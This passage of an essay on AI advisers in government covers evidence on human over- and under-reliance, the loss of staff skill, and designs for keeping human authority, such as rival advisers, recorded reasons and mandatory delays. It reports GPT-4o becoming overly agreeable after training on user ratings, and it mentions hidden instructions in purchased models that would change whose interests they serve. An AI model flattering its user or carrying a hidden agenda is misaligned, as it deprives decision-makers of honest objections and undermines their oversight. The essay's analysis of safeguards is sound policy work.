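Both arguments depend on how people respond to advice, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 found people trusting AI too much in some cases and too little in others. A single AI adviser talked many people out of correct answers in Rahman and colleagues' study, while players in Zhu and colleagues' trading game often altered or ignored the AI's good proposals. In the venture study, adding the best investor's judgement to the best model's ranking made the ranking less accurate.

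These results count against the idea that including a human in the process improves decisions. But the experiments were short and most participants had little at stake, so they don't show what happens to a minister after two years of using these tools. They also didn't measure whether people lose skill when they stop practising, which is central to the worry about erosion.

An AI adviser can also hide the problem by agreeing with its user. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became too agreeable in 2025. OpenAI attributed this partly to training on users' positive and negative ratings, and admitted that it had no specific test for the fault before release. A minister with such an adviser would seem to be using her own judgement, because the advice would keep matching her opinions, but she would hear few of the objections that might have made her reconsider.

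A ministry could lose skill even if no individual forgets anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon take over. If a ministry replaces 10% of its staff each year and new recruits never analyse a policy without AI, then after seven years fewer than half of its staff will have ever done so. The ministry could still switch off its AI adviser, but it would have fewer people able to do the work instead.

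Better AI advisers may make overriding them look worse. Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. The minister catches five of its ten errors but wrongly overrides five of its right answers, so the final score is still 90. If a new model gets 98 right and she is exactly as careful as before, she catches one of its two errors but wrongly overrides about five right answers, so her overrides lower the score from 98 to about 94. Somebody will propose taking away her power to override, and these scores will support the proposal.

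But the average counts all errors equally. Suppose that one of the two remaining errors would do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A minister with an even chance of catching it would prevent, on average, as much harm as 50 ordinary mistakes would do, and her five or so needless overrides would do about as much harm as five. It would be sensible to let the adviser decide small matters that are easy to reverse, and keep people in charge of decisions where a single error could be terrible. The minister would also have to keep her judgment sharp enough to catch the error, although she would see few errors to learn from.

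### Keeping authority real

Designers can do several things to help her, but all of them take some time, and speed was a large part of the reason for building the tools. The delays can be compared using a hypothetical ministry that took 30 working days to reach a typical decision before it had AI and can now do so in one.

| Design | What it protects | How it can fail | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
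| Advice without execution: only a person can act on a recommendation | The power to refuse | People approve everything out of habit | About 1 day of waiting for the person |
| Rival advisers: independent systems answer the same question | The ability to spot bad advice and replace a supplier | The systems share the same faults | 3 days when they disagree |
| Recorded reasons: the minister writes down why she decided | Other people's ability to challenge the decision | The AI writes the reasons | About an hour |
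| Mandatory delay: the decision takes effect only after a fixed period | The chance to reverse it before it does harm | Nobody uses the time, or every decision becomes an emergency | 7 days, for decisions that are hard to reverse |
| Practice without AI: staff regularly do the analysis themselves | The skill to judge | Staff treat it as a drill | No delay if they practise on old cases, but it takes up their time |

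If the advisers disagree on a fifth of the questions and a tenth of the decisions are hard to reverse, all five designs together raise the average decision time from one day to about 3.4 days. That is still almost nine times faster than the ministry was before. Judging by these figures, which are invented, a ministry could probably use most of these protections for ordinary decisions, such as a licensing law, that don't have to be made within a day.

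Limiting AI to advice protects the human role least when the AI drafts a finished order and the minister only has to press a button to approve it. It gives more protection when human officials carry out the order, because the minister can refuse the AI's advice and the officials can refuse the minister. Of all the designs, this one keeps the state most dependent on people, but having human staff carry out each decision would take far longer than a day. If AI takes over policing and defence, Shulman wants the systems to reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. He would have rival parties audit the systems' principles and require a large majority to approve them. Otherwise, whoever commanded the machines could overthrow the government without having to persuade any soldiers.

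Rival advisers help only to the extent that their errors differ. If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If half of each adviser's errors come from a fault they share, both are wrong on about 5%. prue fears that governments will rely on a few companies whose models have similar designs and training data. In prue's hypothetical crisis, all the models mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, and officials used to good advice don't question the models. prue suggests following the US Defense Department, which from the 1960s to the 1980s required at least two plants to be able to make each critical electronic component. A second supplier also makes it practical to remove the first, which would weaken trust lock-in.

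Shulman thinks that if the left and the right each train a model to predict the world accurately and both models give the same answer, voters should take that as seriously as agreement among scientists of different religions about the age of the dinosaurs. This argument is persuasive if the two sides built their models separately, but much less so if both bought the same model and renamed it. He also warns that nobody can yet reliably check a purchased model for a hidden instruction that would change whose interests it serves.

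Recorded reasons work best if the minister writes down her own view before she sees the advice. Shulman mentions a similar practice in science, in which journals accept a study based on its plan and promise to publish it whatever the result. He says these studies hold up when others repeat them, while only about half of those in prestigious journals do. If the minister recorded her first opinion, parliament could see how often the advice changed her mind, and whether she was right when it didn't. The record would also protect her if she rejected the advice for good reasons but was unlucky.

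Mandatory delay gives courts, journalists and the opposition time to object. But Shulman suggests speeding up the checks on government as well. If technology changes ten or a hundred times faster, a government could transform a country within one term, so he would consider more frequent elections and very rapid judicial review. This would not slow the government much between elections. It would be hard to arrange, and his interviewer pointed out that the United States would probably need to amend its constitution.

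Practice without AI can include the test with planted errors, which keeps the minister alert and shows whether she would catch a real error. The ministry should probably let staff practise on past cases or alongside the AI, since people who are out of practice may make worse decisions on live cases.

None of these designs suits a crisis that unfolds as fast as AI systems can act. A seven-day delay would be absurd in MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated Cuban Missile Crisis. A government that expects its rival to act within the hour will drop its safeguards first and review them afterwards, as the argument for erosion predicts. Before a crisis, it could decide which steps an AI system may never take without a person. It could also agree with its rival that both will wait. A government that pauses alone may lose the contest, but if both must wait a day before escalating, neither gains by being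 faster. Each would still need the verification tools to check that the other was keeping to the agreement.
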